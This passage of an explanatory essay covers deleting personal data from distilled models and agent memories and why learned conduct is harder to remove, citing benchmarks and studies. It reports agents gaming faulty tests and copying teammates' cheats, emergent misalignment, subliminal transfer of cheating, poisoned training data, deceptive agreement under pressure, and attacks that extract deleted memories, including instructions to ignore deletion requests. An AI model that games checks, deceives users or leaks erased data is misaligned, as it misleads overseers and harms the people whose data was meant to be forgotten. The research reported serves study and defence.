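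A distilled student can contain none of the teacher's weights and may still have learned the former customer's details if they appeared in the answers it imitated. If the company kept those answers as text, it can search them for the details, which makes the student easier to check than the teacher. The search can't find everything the student may have learned, because a student that imitates the teacher's full probabilities gets information that isn't in the written answers, and some traits can pass to a student through data that seem unrelated to them.

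The duty to inform recipients under Article 19 is easy to meet for copies of tickets, because the notice can list ticket numbers for the recipient to look up. A firm that received a merged model can't use such a list. It needs to know which version to stop using, and it needs a replacement.

| Descendant | What the company has to do | What the lineage record must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Another copy of the adapter | Delete it | Every place where the adapter is stored |
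| Merged model | Repeat the merge with the retrained fine-tune | Versions of the base model and each fine-tune, and their proportions |
| Merged model with further training | Repeat the merge, then the later training | The same, plus the later data and settings in order |
| Compressed version | Compress the corrected model and delete the old version | The model it came from |
| Distilled student | Search the teacher's answers, and retrain the student if they contain the data | The teacher's version, the questions and the answers |
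| Model held by a recipient | Send a notice and a replacement | The recipient, the version and the date |

The recipient may have built other models from its copy, as Clarifai's customers might have done. The company can't list or correct these. Xu and colleagues recommend that an operator treat copies it knows about but can't inspect as untested obligations, and separately disclose where it doesn't know the lineage. A company that followed this advice would have to tell the former customer that it had replaced its own models but didn't know what had become of the versions it gave away.

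## Can an agent with a memory be made to forget?

Retraining the fine-tuned model doesn't change the notes that the support assistant keeps on each customer. These notes are ordinary text in a database, so the company can read and delete them. But the assistant writes the notes, often by rewording older ones, so the same information can end up in several.

### How one remark becomes five entries

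Suppose the former customer once told the assistant, "Sorry I paid late, I'm getting divorced and moved out in March", and the assistant waived the late fee. Depending on its memory software, it could save the remark in five forms:

| Kind of memory | What the assistant might save |
|---|---|
| Raw turn | The customer's message, word for word |
| Extracted fact | "Getting divorced, moved out in March" |
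| Summary | "Apologised for late payment, family problems, fee waived" |
| User profile | "Going through a hard time, be lenient about payments" |
| Learned procedure | "If a customer mentions a separation, waive the late fee" |

The raw turn is a plain copy. For the other entries, a language model processes the conversation and selects what to keep. Mem0, a common memory program, compares each new message with similar stored facts, then adds, changes or deletes an entry. SimpleMem, another memory program, condenses each stretch of conversation into notes once and never edits them. A procedure is a lesson an agent draws from a task that seemed to go well. Ding and colleagues warn that an agent may apply such a lesson where it doesn't fit.

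While the conversation is still open, the remark also affects the running task. The assistant may have planned to send a letter to the new address. The server also keeps a *KV cache*, which stores the model's intermediate calculations for the text it has read, so that the model doesn't have to repeat them for every new word. For Ding and colleagues, lasting state also includes open tasks, permissions, login credentials and the conditions that make an agent act unprompted. An example would be a reminder to call the customer "after the court date", which hints at the divorce without mentioning it.

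### Deleting only the message

If the company deletes the raw turn, the other four entries remain. Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026), in *AfterDeleteBench*, measured how much an agent can still reveal after such a deletion. They gave an agent a secret code, had the memory software write a summary, and then deleted the original record. A second agent went through the same steps but never received the code. When they asked for the code once, directly, the first agent gave it for 136 of 200 invented users and the second never did, so the first wasn't guessing.

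The experiment's design largely guaranteed that result, because the summary copied the records word for word. In a more informative second experiment, the researchers stored the three parts of each code in separate entries, along with a public rule for combining them, so the complete code appeared nowhere in memory. Three models still reconstructed it in 62% to 99% of cases. Without the third part, they never produced the full code, but they often gave the other two parts.

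*Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) rightly scores a deletion by its worst layer, so a secret that someone can still recover from the summary counts as recoverable even if the raw record is gone.

Searching the memory for related entries helps, but it misses some. *MemCut* (2026) tested what agents could still infer after a cleanup. In 12 of 16 configurations, the facts that survived best were those that depend on a chain of relations. For example, one note might say that Jonas is the customer's husband, and another that Jonas is keeping the old flat. Together they suggest a divorce, but neither mentions one, so a search for that word may rank both too low to return them.

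### Asking the assistant to forget

A customer has no access to the company's database and would probably just tell the assistant to forget the divorce. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, tested whether this works. Their benchmark, BEMULA, contains 50 conversations between invented users and an assistant, spread over 746 sessions. Language models wrote the conversations, including 135 requests to forget something:

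- 32 requests concern a single fact, such as a medical examination;
- 23 concern a combination of facts;
- 26 concern a whole category, such as everything about the user's finances;
- 13 concern something the user never stated but the assistant could infer, such as how long they have lived at their address;
- 20 concern a period, such as everything from around June 2024;
- 21 replace an old fact with a new one.

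Each conversation has a control version that is identical except that small talk of similar length replaces every request to forget and the assistant's confirmation. Without this version, a program that never saved anything would get a perfect score for forgetting. When LangMem, one of the tested programs, ran on the model Qwen3-32B, it recalled only 21.9% of the target facts in the control version, so its failure to recall the rest after a request to forget is not evidence that it deleted them.

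The 1,742 questions form five suites. Retention questions test whether the system saved the target facts in the control version, and efficacy questions cover the same facts after the request. Preservation questions cover facts that nobody wanted removed. Relearning questions check that the system can still save a new fact of the same kind, since a customer who has an old address deleted may want to give a new one. The largest suite consists of 1,030 attacks, including indirect questions, yes-or-no guesses, role play, an instruction to ignore earlier deletion requests, and questions that combine related facts.

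Xie and colleagues tested six memory programs and a model that had the entire conversation in its prompt. The table gives the results in percent, first with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna as the underlying model, then with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

| System | Recalled target facts in the control version | Forgot on request | Kept other facts | Withstood attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entire conversation in the prompt | 84.4 / 75.0 | 26.8 / 53.6 | 73.3 / 46.0 | 27.6 / 32.9 |
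| Naive RAG | 75.9 / 72.8 | 14.7 / 12.5 | 67.3 / 64.7 | 12.9 / 11.8 |
| LangMem | 50.4 / 92.0 | 37.9 / 40.6 | 20.0 / 74.0 | 25.6 / 35.7 |
| Mem0 | 89.7 / 87.9 | 8.5 / 17.0 | 80.0 / 86.7 | 4.7 / 12.6 |
| A-MEM | 80.4 / 73.2 | 33.0 / 29.5 | 59.3 / 54.0 | 24.7 / 21.2 |
| LightMem | 92.9 / 94.6 | 17.9 / 12.9 | 88.0 / 94.0 | 18.0 / 10.4 |
| SimpleMem | 93.3 / 90.6 | 16.1 / 17.9 | 82.7 / 84.7 | 18.7 / 20.0 |

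A request passes only if the system correctly answers all of the request's questions and the three preservation questions for that conversation. LangMem with DeepSeek did best, passing two of 135 requests (1.5%). Most systems passed none. This is a harsh standard, because a typical request involves more than a dozen questions. A system with a 90% chance of getting each of 13 independent questions right would pass only about a quarter of its requests. The scores in the individual columns are therefore more informative, though they are also poor.

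Mem0, LightMem, SimpleMem and Naive RAG mostly kept the data they were asked to delete, and indirect questions were enough to extract it. With GPT-5.6-Luna, Mem0 withstood only 2.4% of these questions, and all four programs leaked less often when told to ignore deletion requests than when asked indirectly. The model with the entire conversation in its prompt was more vulnerable to being told to ignore deletion requests. It still had the data and was only following an instruction not to reveal it, and with GPT-5.6-Luna it withstood just 9.7% of the attacks that told it to disregard that instruction.

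LangMem with GPT-5.6-Luna deleted too much, including a street address that no request had mentioned, but its preservation score of 20.0% exaggerates the damage. A system gets credit for keeping a fact only if it also knew the fact in the control version, and LangMem had saved just half of the target facts there. Likewise, a system gets no credit for an attack that fails even in the control version, so a score of 25.6% doesn't mean that the other 74.4% of attacks succeeded.

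When DeepSeek had the whole conversation, it kept only 46.0% of the facts it hadn't been asked to forget, even though it couldn't delete anything. In 66 of its 81 failures, it replied that it didn't have the information. A customer who asked this assistant to forget their divorce might find it also refused to discuss their broadband speed.

The overall score penalises both kinds of failure:

$$\text{Score} = \sqrt{F \cdot A} \times \sqrt{P \cdot R}$$

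where $F$ is the share forgotten on request, $A$ the share of attacks withstood, $P$ the share of other facts kept, and $R$ the share of new facts learned. A program that wipes its entire memory has $P = 0$ and scores zero. The highest score was 31.0%, again for LangMem with DeepSeek.

### Why the requests had so little effect

In most of these programs, a request to forget cannot delete anything. Naive RAG saves the request as another message, so its memory now also contains "please forget that I'm getting divorced". LightMem merges and updates its notes offline, too late for the test. A-MEM can rewrite a related note but not delete one. Mem0 can delete a fact, but its own software controls whether it does. Only LangMem has a separate way to remove notes during a conversation, which Xie and colleagues had to switch on because it is off by default. It can remove only the notes it retrieves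 at that moment. With GPT-5.6-Luna, its efficacy fell from 66.7% for the shortest conversations to 21.9% for the longest.

Replacing a fact worked much better than removing one. With the two stronger models, every system gave the new value at least 61.9% of the time. But the old value usually remained, and no system withstood more than 30.5% of the attacks on it. Requests about a category or a period were hardest, because the system has to find many entries that may share no words with the request.

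A language model graded the answers, and a human checker agreed with it on 98 of 100. The main limitation is that Xie and colleagues never called a program's own delete function, so BEMULA shows only what a customer can achieve by asking, and doesn't test what the company's engineers can do in the database. Companies could avoid much of this failure by having the assistant pass deletion requests to ordinary software that has access to the database.

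### Weights, memory and tools together

An agent can also recover a deleted note from its weights or through a tool. Lin and colleagues built their benchmark, AUBench, to test all three channels. They took the models that had unlearned ten invented authors and gave them Mem0, a search tool for a fixed set of local web pages, or both. The results for KL minimization, one of the three unlearning methods they tested, show how much the outcome can change:

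| What the agent could use | Llama: authors to forget | Llama: authors to keep | Qwen: authors to forget | Qwen: authors to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 47.9 | 50.4 | 16.8 | 19.1 |
| Weights and memory | 45.9 | 71.2 | 30.1 | 48.8 |
| Weights and search | 16.9 | 24.8 | 14.9 | 18.7 |
| All three | 19.1 | 28.5 | 36.9 | 63.0 |

As before, the scores measure how many words an answer shares with the correct one. The Qwen model seemed to have forgotten more than the models from the other two methods when tested on its weights alone, but its answers revealed the most when it had memory and search. A developer that tests only the model could therefore choose the worst method for the finished agent.

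The low scores with search alone don't show better forgetting. Scores also fell for the authors to keep, and the Qwen models gave empty answers to between a quarter and more than half of the questions about the authors to forget. The complete Qwen agent in the last row used search for only 0.5% of those questions, so most of its gain probably came from memory.

That gain is harder to interpret because Lin and colleagues describe the memory and the web pages inconsistently. In a caption, they say that neither contained any record of the ten authors to be forgotten. But when they explain how they built the benchmark, they describe pages and records for all 200 authors, which would include those ten. If the memory did contain their records, the experiment shows only that an agent can look up information that was never deleted. If it didn't, the higher scores must have another cause, such as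 notes on other authors that helped the model phrase its answers.

One example supports the first reading. The Qwen model that had invented a childhood for Raven Marais, one of the ten authors, correctly mentioned a zoologist mother when it had the memory. Under either reading, AUBench can't show how well deleting something from the memory works, because Lin and colleagues did not make such a deletion and retest the agent.

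### Following a message to the notes derived from it

To delete the five entries together, the company needs a lineage record that links each message to the notes derived from it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Unlearning*, use such a record in SBU, the method whose model still answered 73% of the questions about deleted medical items. For each deletion, SBU works as follows:

1. It adds the message's ID to a blocklist, so that searches skip the message at once.
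2. It follows the links from the message to every summary, lesson and other entry derived from it.
3. It marks the lessons as outdated. For entries with several sources it lowers a counter, and it removes an entry when the counter reaches zero.
4. It deletes the message and its embedding, and rebuilds the search index once the blocklist has more than 100 entries.
5. It trains the model to be uncertain about the deleted content.

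The last step is meant to prevent what Wang and colleagues call *backflow*. If information about the divorce remains in the model, the model may repeat it in a later conversation, and the memory software may save it again. SBU cleans the memory first so that retrieved notes can't reintroduce the fact during this training.

The counter in step 3 can leave erasure incomplete. Wang and colleagues' formal definition removes everything derived from the message, but their procedure keeps entries that have other sources. Suppose a weekly summary draws on 40 conversations and mentions the former customer's divorce. The other 39 conversations keep the counter above zero, so the summary stays and may still include the sentence about the divorce.

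Saleh and colleagues tested a safer rule. They removed every summary that had used the deleted record and rebuilt it from the remaining records. The agent then revealed none of the secrets in any setting where it had previously revealed some. This method requires a complete record of which summaries used which data, which a real company may not have, and it requires source material to rebuild from. If the broadband company deletes raw conversations after 30 days, as storage limitation might require, it can't rebuild an older summary to leave out the divorce. It has to discard the summary or edit it by hand.

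The same researchers also tried a filter that stops the agent from saving a deleted secret again. Like a suppression list with keyed hashes, it recognises the secret without storing it in readable form. The filter blocked new copies but had no effect on existing ones, and it would miss a reworded version because it matches only exact text.

*Forget the Lineage* applies crypto-shredding to the whole chain. It makes each memory's key depend on the keys of the memories it came from, so destroying the original message's key also makes the summary unreadable. In the test, an attacker had every file and all the current keys. After ordinary deletion, the attacker recovered all 35 planted secrets. When each memory or each period had its own key, the attacker still recovered 22, but with linked keys the attacker recovered none.

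Linked keys destroy a lot of harmless information too. If users ask the system to forget a random share $p$ of all messages, a memory derived from $f$ messages survives with a probability of about

$$(1 - p)^f$$

With $p = 1\%$, a fact taken from one message has a 99% chance of surviving, but a summary of 100 messages has only a 37% chance. The company could limit the losses by writing shorter summaries and never combining different customers' messages in one summary.

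### Rewinding a running task

These methods remove information from stored memory but not from a conversation that is still open. In *Forgetting Without Restarting*, Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested agents that had read a piece of information and then used it in answers, summaries and plans. Even with the saved record deleted, the information leaked in 86% to 100% of sessions, depending on the test suite, exactly as often as without deletion.

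After the researchers told the agent to forget something, they tried six different prompts per session, including one that asked what it had been told to forget. In every session, at least one prompt recovered the information. The instruction had seemed to work better before they asked more questions.

Yao and colleagues' solution is to rewind the task. Number its steps from 1 to $T$, and suppose the information first appears at step $\tau$ (tau). The state before step $\tau$ can't contain any trace of it. Everything afterwards might, because the model reads its whole context at each step. The method therefore has four stages:

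1. It uses the lineage record to find step $\tau$.
2. It cuts the KV cache back to the last saved point before that step.
3. It removes the information from the recorded inputs and runs the later steps again.
4. It repeats harmless tool calls, such as lookups, but only simulates those with real effects, so that the agent doesn't send the same email twice.

The agent has to repeat $T - \tau + 1$ steps. If the customer mentions the divorce at step 21 ($\tau$) of a 30-step task ($T$), the agent repeats 10 steps instead of 30. Yao and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no exact method can take fewer steps unless it can identify which later calculations used the information.

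In tests, the rewound agent revealed none of the deleted information and matched an agent that had started again without it. The rewound agent recomputed an average of 133 tokens, compared with 1,235 for a full restart. But a restart that reused the cached opening needed only 202, so most of the saving comes from simple caching. The rest relied on knowing which later steps were unrelated to the deleted information, which the researchers supplied in the experiment.

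Another of their tests looked at what the agent did instead of what it said. A user had asked the agent to avoid one of two similar providers and then withdrew that preference. An agent that had never heard the preference avoided the provider 32% of the time. When the researchers deleted the saved record, the agent still avoided the provider every time, without mentioning why. When they removed the original message but kept the notes derived from it, the figure was 80%. Only the methods that rebuilt a clean state brought it back to 32%. Any test that only searches the agent's answers for the deleted words would have missed this influence.

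Rewinding can't recall an email that the agent has already sent or change what is in the model's weights. It also replays the customer's later messages unchanged. If the customer wrote "thanks for being so understanding" after mentioning the divorce, the rewound assistant won't know what the thanks are for and may guess.

### Limiting what someone can infer

Even if the company removes every entry that mentions the divorce, other notes may reveal it. *Inference-Aware & Privacy-Preserving Deletion in Databases* (Chakraborty, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2026) uses a table of employees to illustrate the problem. Someone deletes one employee's salary band, but the table still shows that they are a level 4 software engineer on the advertising team. Two colleagues with the same job and level are both in band B4, so the deleted value is easy to guess.

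Deleting the job, team and level as well would make the record useless, and the pattern of deletions might itself be a clue to the salary. Suppose job and team predict salary only in the higher bands, and the system deletes them only in those cases. Anyone who sees the gaps then knows the salary was high.

Chakraborty and colleagues would therefore limit how much the remaining data and the deletions together can change someone's belief about the deleted value. That change can be measured from what people could have inferred if the value had never been stored. Suppose a reader of the notes would have put the chance of a divorce at 20% because of the customer's separate billing address. If the notes left after a deletion still suggest 70%, the company has more to remove. It doesn't have to get below 20%, because the reader would have suspected that much without the remark.

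The guarantee covers only the inferences that the system knows about. Chakraborty and colleagues express this as

$$\text{Leak}(V, P; \Sigma^*) \le \text{Leak}(V, P; \Sigma) + \text{Slack}$$

where $V$ is the data that remain visible, $P$ is the pattern of deletions, $\Sigma$ is the set of known rules linking the data, and $\Sigma^*$ is the set of all rules that really hold. The slack is whatever the unknown rules reveal.

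Someone can write down most of the rules for a salary table, but an agent's notes can be about anything, and a language model can draw conclusions that nobody listed in advance, so the slack could be large. The risk also changes over time, because a note saved next month may complete a chain of inference that is harmless today. The paper is a research agenda for databases and doesn't test such a guarantee on an agent's memory. For now, the company can at least give the remaining notes to a capable model and ask what it can infer about the customer.

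### What a delete button covers

Deployed assistants offer less than any of these methods. According to *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, users can delete items such as a prompt, a whole session or a fact in a conversation summary. These controls are meant to remove the chosen item, but they don't remove everything derived from it, for example when the model has rephrased a deleted message or used it in another session. The paper proposes a broader definition of deletion that covers both the content matching a request and all later messages derived from that content.

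Self-hosted agents have the same gap. Yao and colleagues describe OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, two personal agents that keep their memory in text files or a small database. Users can delete a stored record, but the deletion doesn't reach the summaries, plans and cache of a running session. According to Wang and colleagues, companies that build on Mem0 have to keep deletions consistent themselves.

A user who sees that a memory is gone still doesn't know whether a summary repeats it, whether an open session is using it, or when the last backup will expire. By the ICO's standard for backups, an assistant should tell users clearly which notes derived from a memory will be deleted with it and which will remain.

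A user can also delete only what the assistant shows them. The former customer might find the extracted fact and the profile on a settings page, but the procedure for waiving fees after a separation would probably be in a memory shared by all customers. That procedure is the entry most likely to cause another unauthorised waiver, but it names nobody, so it is unlikely to be personal data, and an erasure request would leave it in place.

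## Why is conduct harder to remove than a record?

The company can delete the shared procedure for waiving fees after a separation, but the assistant may keep waiving them, because it probably learned the habit in fine-tuning. The engineers could repeat the fine-tuning without the tickets that produced the habit, but they would first have to identify those tickets.

The former customer's tickets are easy to erase because they have an identifier, a known origin and a clear boundary, which erasure practice depends on. Conduct may have none of these, because a habit can come from many examples that each contribute a little, from rewards during training, or from a generalisation that appears in no example. Deleting one source then leaves the habit in place, and no list of records defines what to remove.

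Experiments support much of this argument, but some habits are easier to trace than it suggests.

### Which tickets taught the habit?

*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) separates two goals that are usually both called unlearning. Let $D$ be the training data, $\mathcal{A}$ the training procedure, $S$ the examples on someone's removal list, and $S^{\text{full}}$ all the examples in $D$ that show the same behaviour. *Untraining* aims for $\mathcal{A}(D \setminus S)$, a model trained without the listed examples. *Unlearning*, in the paper's narrower sense, aims for $\mathcal{A}(D \setminus S^{\text{full}})$, a model trained without any example of the behaviour.

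The former customer's request needs only untraining, but removing the fee habit may take more. Suppose 600 of the company's 400,000 tickets show staff waiving a late fee. A search for "waived" finds 450 of them but misses 150 where staff wrote things like "I've taken that charge off for you". If the company retrains without the 450, it has untrained them perfectly, but the assistant may still waive fees because of the other 150.

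The same paper uses a measure called *cross-influence*, which compares models trained with and without one example:

$$\text{xinf}(i, j) = \Pr_{f \sim \mathcal{A}(D)}[f(x_j) = y_j] - \Pr_{f \sim \mathcal{A}(D \setminus \{x_i\})}[f(x_j) = y_j]$$

Here $x_j$ could be a new complaint about a late fee, $y_j$ the response of waiving it, and $i$ one old ticket. With 600 similar tickets, the result for any one of them is probably close to zero, so removing its influence exactly would change almost nothing. But one or two tickets account for nearly all of the memorised divorce.

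A removal method can fail completely if only some of the bad examples are found. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments on corrupted training data in which methods designed for a full list failed "catastrophically" with a partial one. Correctly identifying bad examples may not be enough either. Yoon and colleagues cite tests on *poisoned* data, which an attacker has planted to cause bad behaviour. Existing methods often failed to remove the behaviour even when every example in the forget set (the data to be removed) was poisoned.

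The training passages behind a habit are harder to find than those behind a song, because a habit has no fixed wording to search for. Even for fixed text, finding the right passages is difficult. Jha and Allouah (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, tested ways of finding the passages that let a model reproduce songs and books. When they selected passages by similar wording or exact matches, unlearning those passages often barely suppressed the text. A method that took the final test into account suppressed it almost completely, but also damaged the model's performance on other content.

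Some conduct may have no source examples. In reinforcement learning, a model tries responses and a scoring system rewards the better ones. If the company had trained the assistant this way and rewarded it for satisfied customers, the assistant might have learned to waive fees because doing so raised its score. The behavior would not have come from any old ticket, so the company would have to correct the scoring.

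### A narrow lesson with broad effects

The best-known evidence that a model's conduct can go beyond its training examples is *emergent misalignment*, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned language models on programming tasks in which the assistant supplied code with security flaws and didn't mention them. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the training set had 6,000 examples. Someone searching those examples for extremism or medical advice would have found nothing to delete.

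The researchers also trained models on the same flawed code, but with requests that gave a legitimate purpose for it, such as a computer security course. The broad misbehaviour largely disappeared. What the models learned therefore depended on the apparent reason for the code as well as the code itself. The company's tickets have a similar problem because they show the waiver but not the supervisor's approval that justified it.

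In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether adding good training examples dilutes the effect of bad ones. They trained GPT-4o on mixtures of flawed code and ordinary helpful conversations. On standard questions, the rate of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4%, even when flawed code made up 90% of the mixture. But when the prompt asked for the answer in a code-like template, a model trained on only 20% flawed code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. In another test, a fifth of the training data consisted of fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal recipes without fish. The model responded normally to "I feel bored on a road trip", but 8.7% of its answers about being bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

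Researchers still disagree about why this happens. One explanation is that the model already contains a general "bad character", which narrow training activates because this is easier than learning a special rule for code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that nobody has compared the competing explanations properly, because they rest on different models and datasets. It also warns that the measured rates depend substantially on which judge scores the answers, and that the type of misbehaviour depends on the training data. Flawed code leads more to control-seeking and privacy violations, while bad advice leads to harmful recommendations.

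Another objection, which *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) attributes to Minder and colleagues, is that real training never consists of one narrow set of bad examples. The mixing experiments partly answer this, since adding good data often hid the misbehaviour until something in the prompt resembled the bad examples. For the broadband company, the main danger is probably that fee waivers have taught the assistant to give way in general, rather than to praise dictators. It would then also grant refunds or cancel contracts when a customer complains.

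### A trait in lists of numbers

In emergent misalignment, a person reading the training data could at least see that the code was bad, but *subliminal learning* lacks even that clue. Cloud and colleagues found that when a "teacher" model with some trait generates apparently unrelated data, a "student" model trained on those data can acquire the trait. In their best-known example, a teacher that likes owls writes only lists of numbers, and a student built from the same base model starts to prefer owls too after training on them.

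The effect also extends to misconduct. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) used a chess program that a model can beat only by cheating, for example by overwriting the board. They altered the internal calculations of a Qwen model until it tried to cheat in nearly every game, then had it continue lists of numbers. They kept 100,000 answers containing only numbers and separators and trained three copies of the original model on them. The copies tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Copies trained on numbers from an unaltered model, or from models altered at random, did so in at most 7.3%, so training on numbers alone does not explain the increase.

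The students in the chess test learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities, which is a normal way to distil a model. A company that has only the teacher's finished text may see a weaker effect. Dubiński and colleagues present their results as proof that such transfer can happen and don't estimate how often it does in practice.

Transfer also depends on how closely the two models are related. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found some transfer between different models, but it was much weaker. When teacher and student were the same small Pythia model, 97% of the students preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control model did. When the two differed in their starting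 weights and the order of their training text, only 19% did. The median gain among those students was 0.8 percentage points, compared with 35.3 when teacher and student were the same model.

Tang and colleagues then asked what in the numbers carries the preference. They counted how often the teacher used each number, then made new lists by drawing numbers at random with the same frequencies. These lists kept 40% to 92% of the effect in the Pythia models and 5% to 36% in the OLMo models. Where the effect survived, the preference was partly carried by how often each number appeared across the whole collection. Deleting any one list would hardly change those frequencies, so no single record was responsible for the preference.

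*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) found clusters of related traits, and students sometimes developed a preference similar but not identical to the teacher's. If the broadband company trained a smaller assistant on the current one's answers, removing every answer about fees might not stop the new assistant from picking up the habit, perhaps in a slightly different form.

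### Cheating that spreads between agents

Conduct can also spread without training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass. Vaid told the agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible.

When Vaid had agents work alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat that the automatic check had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. These figures are for one OpenAI model, but the other OpenAI models and two open models also copied cheats, to varying degrees. Claude Opus 5.5 did not, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

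Cheating carried over to a second problem in the same conversation, even though that problem's record was empty. The rate was 70% among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% among agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% against 32%. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second.

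These later results are encouraging because they show that deletion can sometimes remove most of a habit. The models' weights never changed, so most of the habit was in the conversation, and starting a new one removed most of it.

Marking a bad example as wrong worked less well. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record still copied it. Adding a line to the record about an audit that had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. Vaid did not test removing the cheat from the record. Until someone tests this, the company should probably delete the assistant's notes about successful waivers instead of adding a warning to them.

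Vaid also found that agents cheated even when there was no example of cheating to delete. Telling single agents that the system accepts code if it passes the visible tests was enough to make 30 of 68 cheat. Among agents in teams who saw an empty record and were not told this, 4 of 68 cheated.

### Removing one habit can disturb others

If conduct has no clear boundary, trying to remove it may also remove other behaviour. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, tried to stop two models of about seven billion parameters from refusing requests in a single area. They used negative preference optimization (NPO), with the refusals as the unwanted answers. The table gives the Mistral model's refusal scores when the target was general safety. For the last column, the researchers also trained the model on refusals it should keep.

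| Area | Before | After unlearning | With examples to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (the target) | 94.0 | 36.6 | 40.9 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 39.5 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 67.0 | 10.0 | 69.5 |
| Medical and legal | 45.8 | 16.7 | 26.0 |
| Privacy | 28.0 | 9.5 | 18.0 |

The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by only about one point, so a company that checked only that score would have missed the damage. The extra examples fully restored refusals about cybersecurity but not those in the other three areas.

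How far the damage spread depended on the target. When Mushtaq and colleagues removed refusals about cybersecurity, safety refusals fell from 94 to 64, but refusals about bias hardly changed. Ordinary fine-tuning for the same purpose had similar side effects, so the problem isn't specific to unlearning. The paper's title also goes further than its evidence, because a model that refuses less often isn't necessarily malicious.

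Other removals have had much smaller side effects. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) examined a model that had unlearned Harry Potter. The model's completions of text about other people and things became vaguer and less accurate, but the effect was mild, and almost nothing changed on questions about the model's character or truthfulness. Facts about a fictional school are probably less entangled with the rest of a model than the tendency to refuse is.

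The company could also err in the opposite direction by training the assistant so hard against waiving fees that it starts to refuse refunds customers are owed.

### Conduct that can be traced

Some conduct does depend heavily on a small part of the training data. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research in which fine-tuning on 100 harmless-looking examples made a model follow harmful requests in over 70% of attacks, compared with 13% for 100 examples chosen at random. The damaging examples were disproportionately lists, bullet points and maths questions, which nobody would have picked out by reading them.

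The earlier researchers found those examples through their *gradients*, the directions in which training on each example would push the model's weights. If a training example and a harmful answer push the weights in similar directions, the example may have contributed to the harmful behaviour, even if the two texts have nothing in common.

Reddy and colleagues applied this idea to emergent misalignment. They took 6,000 examples of flawed code and 6,000 closely matched examples of secure code, and compared their gradients with those of harmful answers from models trained on the flawed code. For a Mistral model, a randomly chosen flawed example scored higher than a randomly chosen secure one 86.5% of the time. For a Qwen model, it did so 60.4% of the time, not much better than the 50% expected by chance. The link between the flawed code and the harmful answers is therefore measurable, but in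 the Qwen model it is too weak to identify an individual example as a cause.

Scoring training examples is more useful for filtering a dataset than for erasing a record. Reddy and colleagues scored all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, and removed the fifth that best matched unsafe answers, about 188,000 examples. An automated attack succeeded up to 22% less often against models trained on the rest, and the models mostly kept their abilities. A company could accept losing that much data to improve its product, but erasing a record is a far smaller removal.

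Even if conduct has no location in the data, it may have one in the model's internal calculations. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that training on bad data from four unrelated fields used the same small set of directions in those calculations, which the model already contained. Adding these directions to an untouched model made it misbehave. Blocking them during fine-tuning prevented the broad misbehaviour, but editing the weights afterwards did not remove the disposition.

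Steering a finished model while it answers works better, but only partly. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a Llama model that gave misaligned answers 40.7% of the time after training on risky financial advice. Pushing its calculations toward honesty lowered this to 24.2% or 20.8%, depending on the method.

Even traits that a student model acquires subliminally from a teacher leave traces in the training data and in the student's weights. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites evidence that the transfer depends mainly on a few tokens at which teachers with different traits would have chosen differently, and that leaving these tokens out of the training mostly stops the transfer. The paper's own method identifies the acquired trait from the changes in the student's weights, without the training data. An operator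 could use this method to discover an unknown habit.

An operator can often train unwanted conduct away without finding its source. When Dubiński and colleagues trained their model, which had learned from flawed code, on another 10,000 examples of good conversation, its misaligned answers to standard questions almost disappeared. With a prompt that looked like code, 0.41% of its answers were still misaligned, about ten times the rate without the prompt. That would be good enough for many purposes.

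Tang and Khanna (2026) probably achieved the most precise removal so far, in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*. They wanted to stop two reasoning models from agreeing with false statements under pressure, for example when told to keep the user happy, without removing the models' knowledge of the right answers. They therefore targeted the link between a situation and a response.

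Tang and Khanna paired each question with and without the pressure, using only questions that the model answered truthfully without it and falsely with it. One obvious remedy is to train the model to give its unpressured answer either way. This cut deception on new questions from 50.4% to 2.5% in one model and from 66.6% to 0.7% in the other. But the models also learned to ignore their instructions in general, which Tang and Khanna call *context blindness*. Before the training, the models kept 28 and 27 of the 30 secrets they were asked to keep, such as a surprise party. Afterward, each kept only two.

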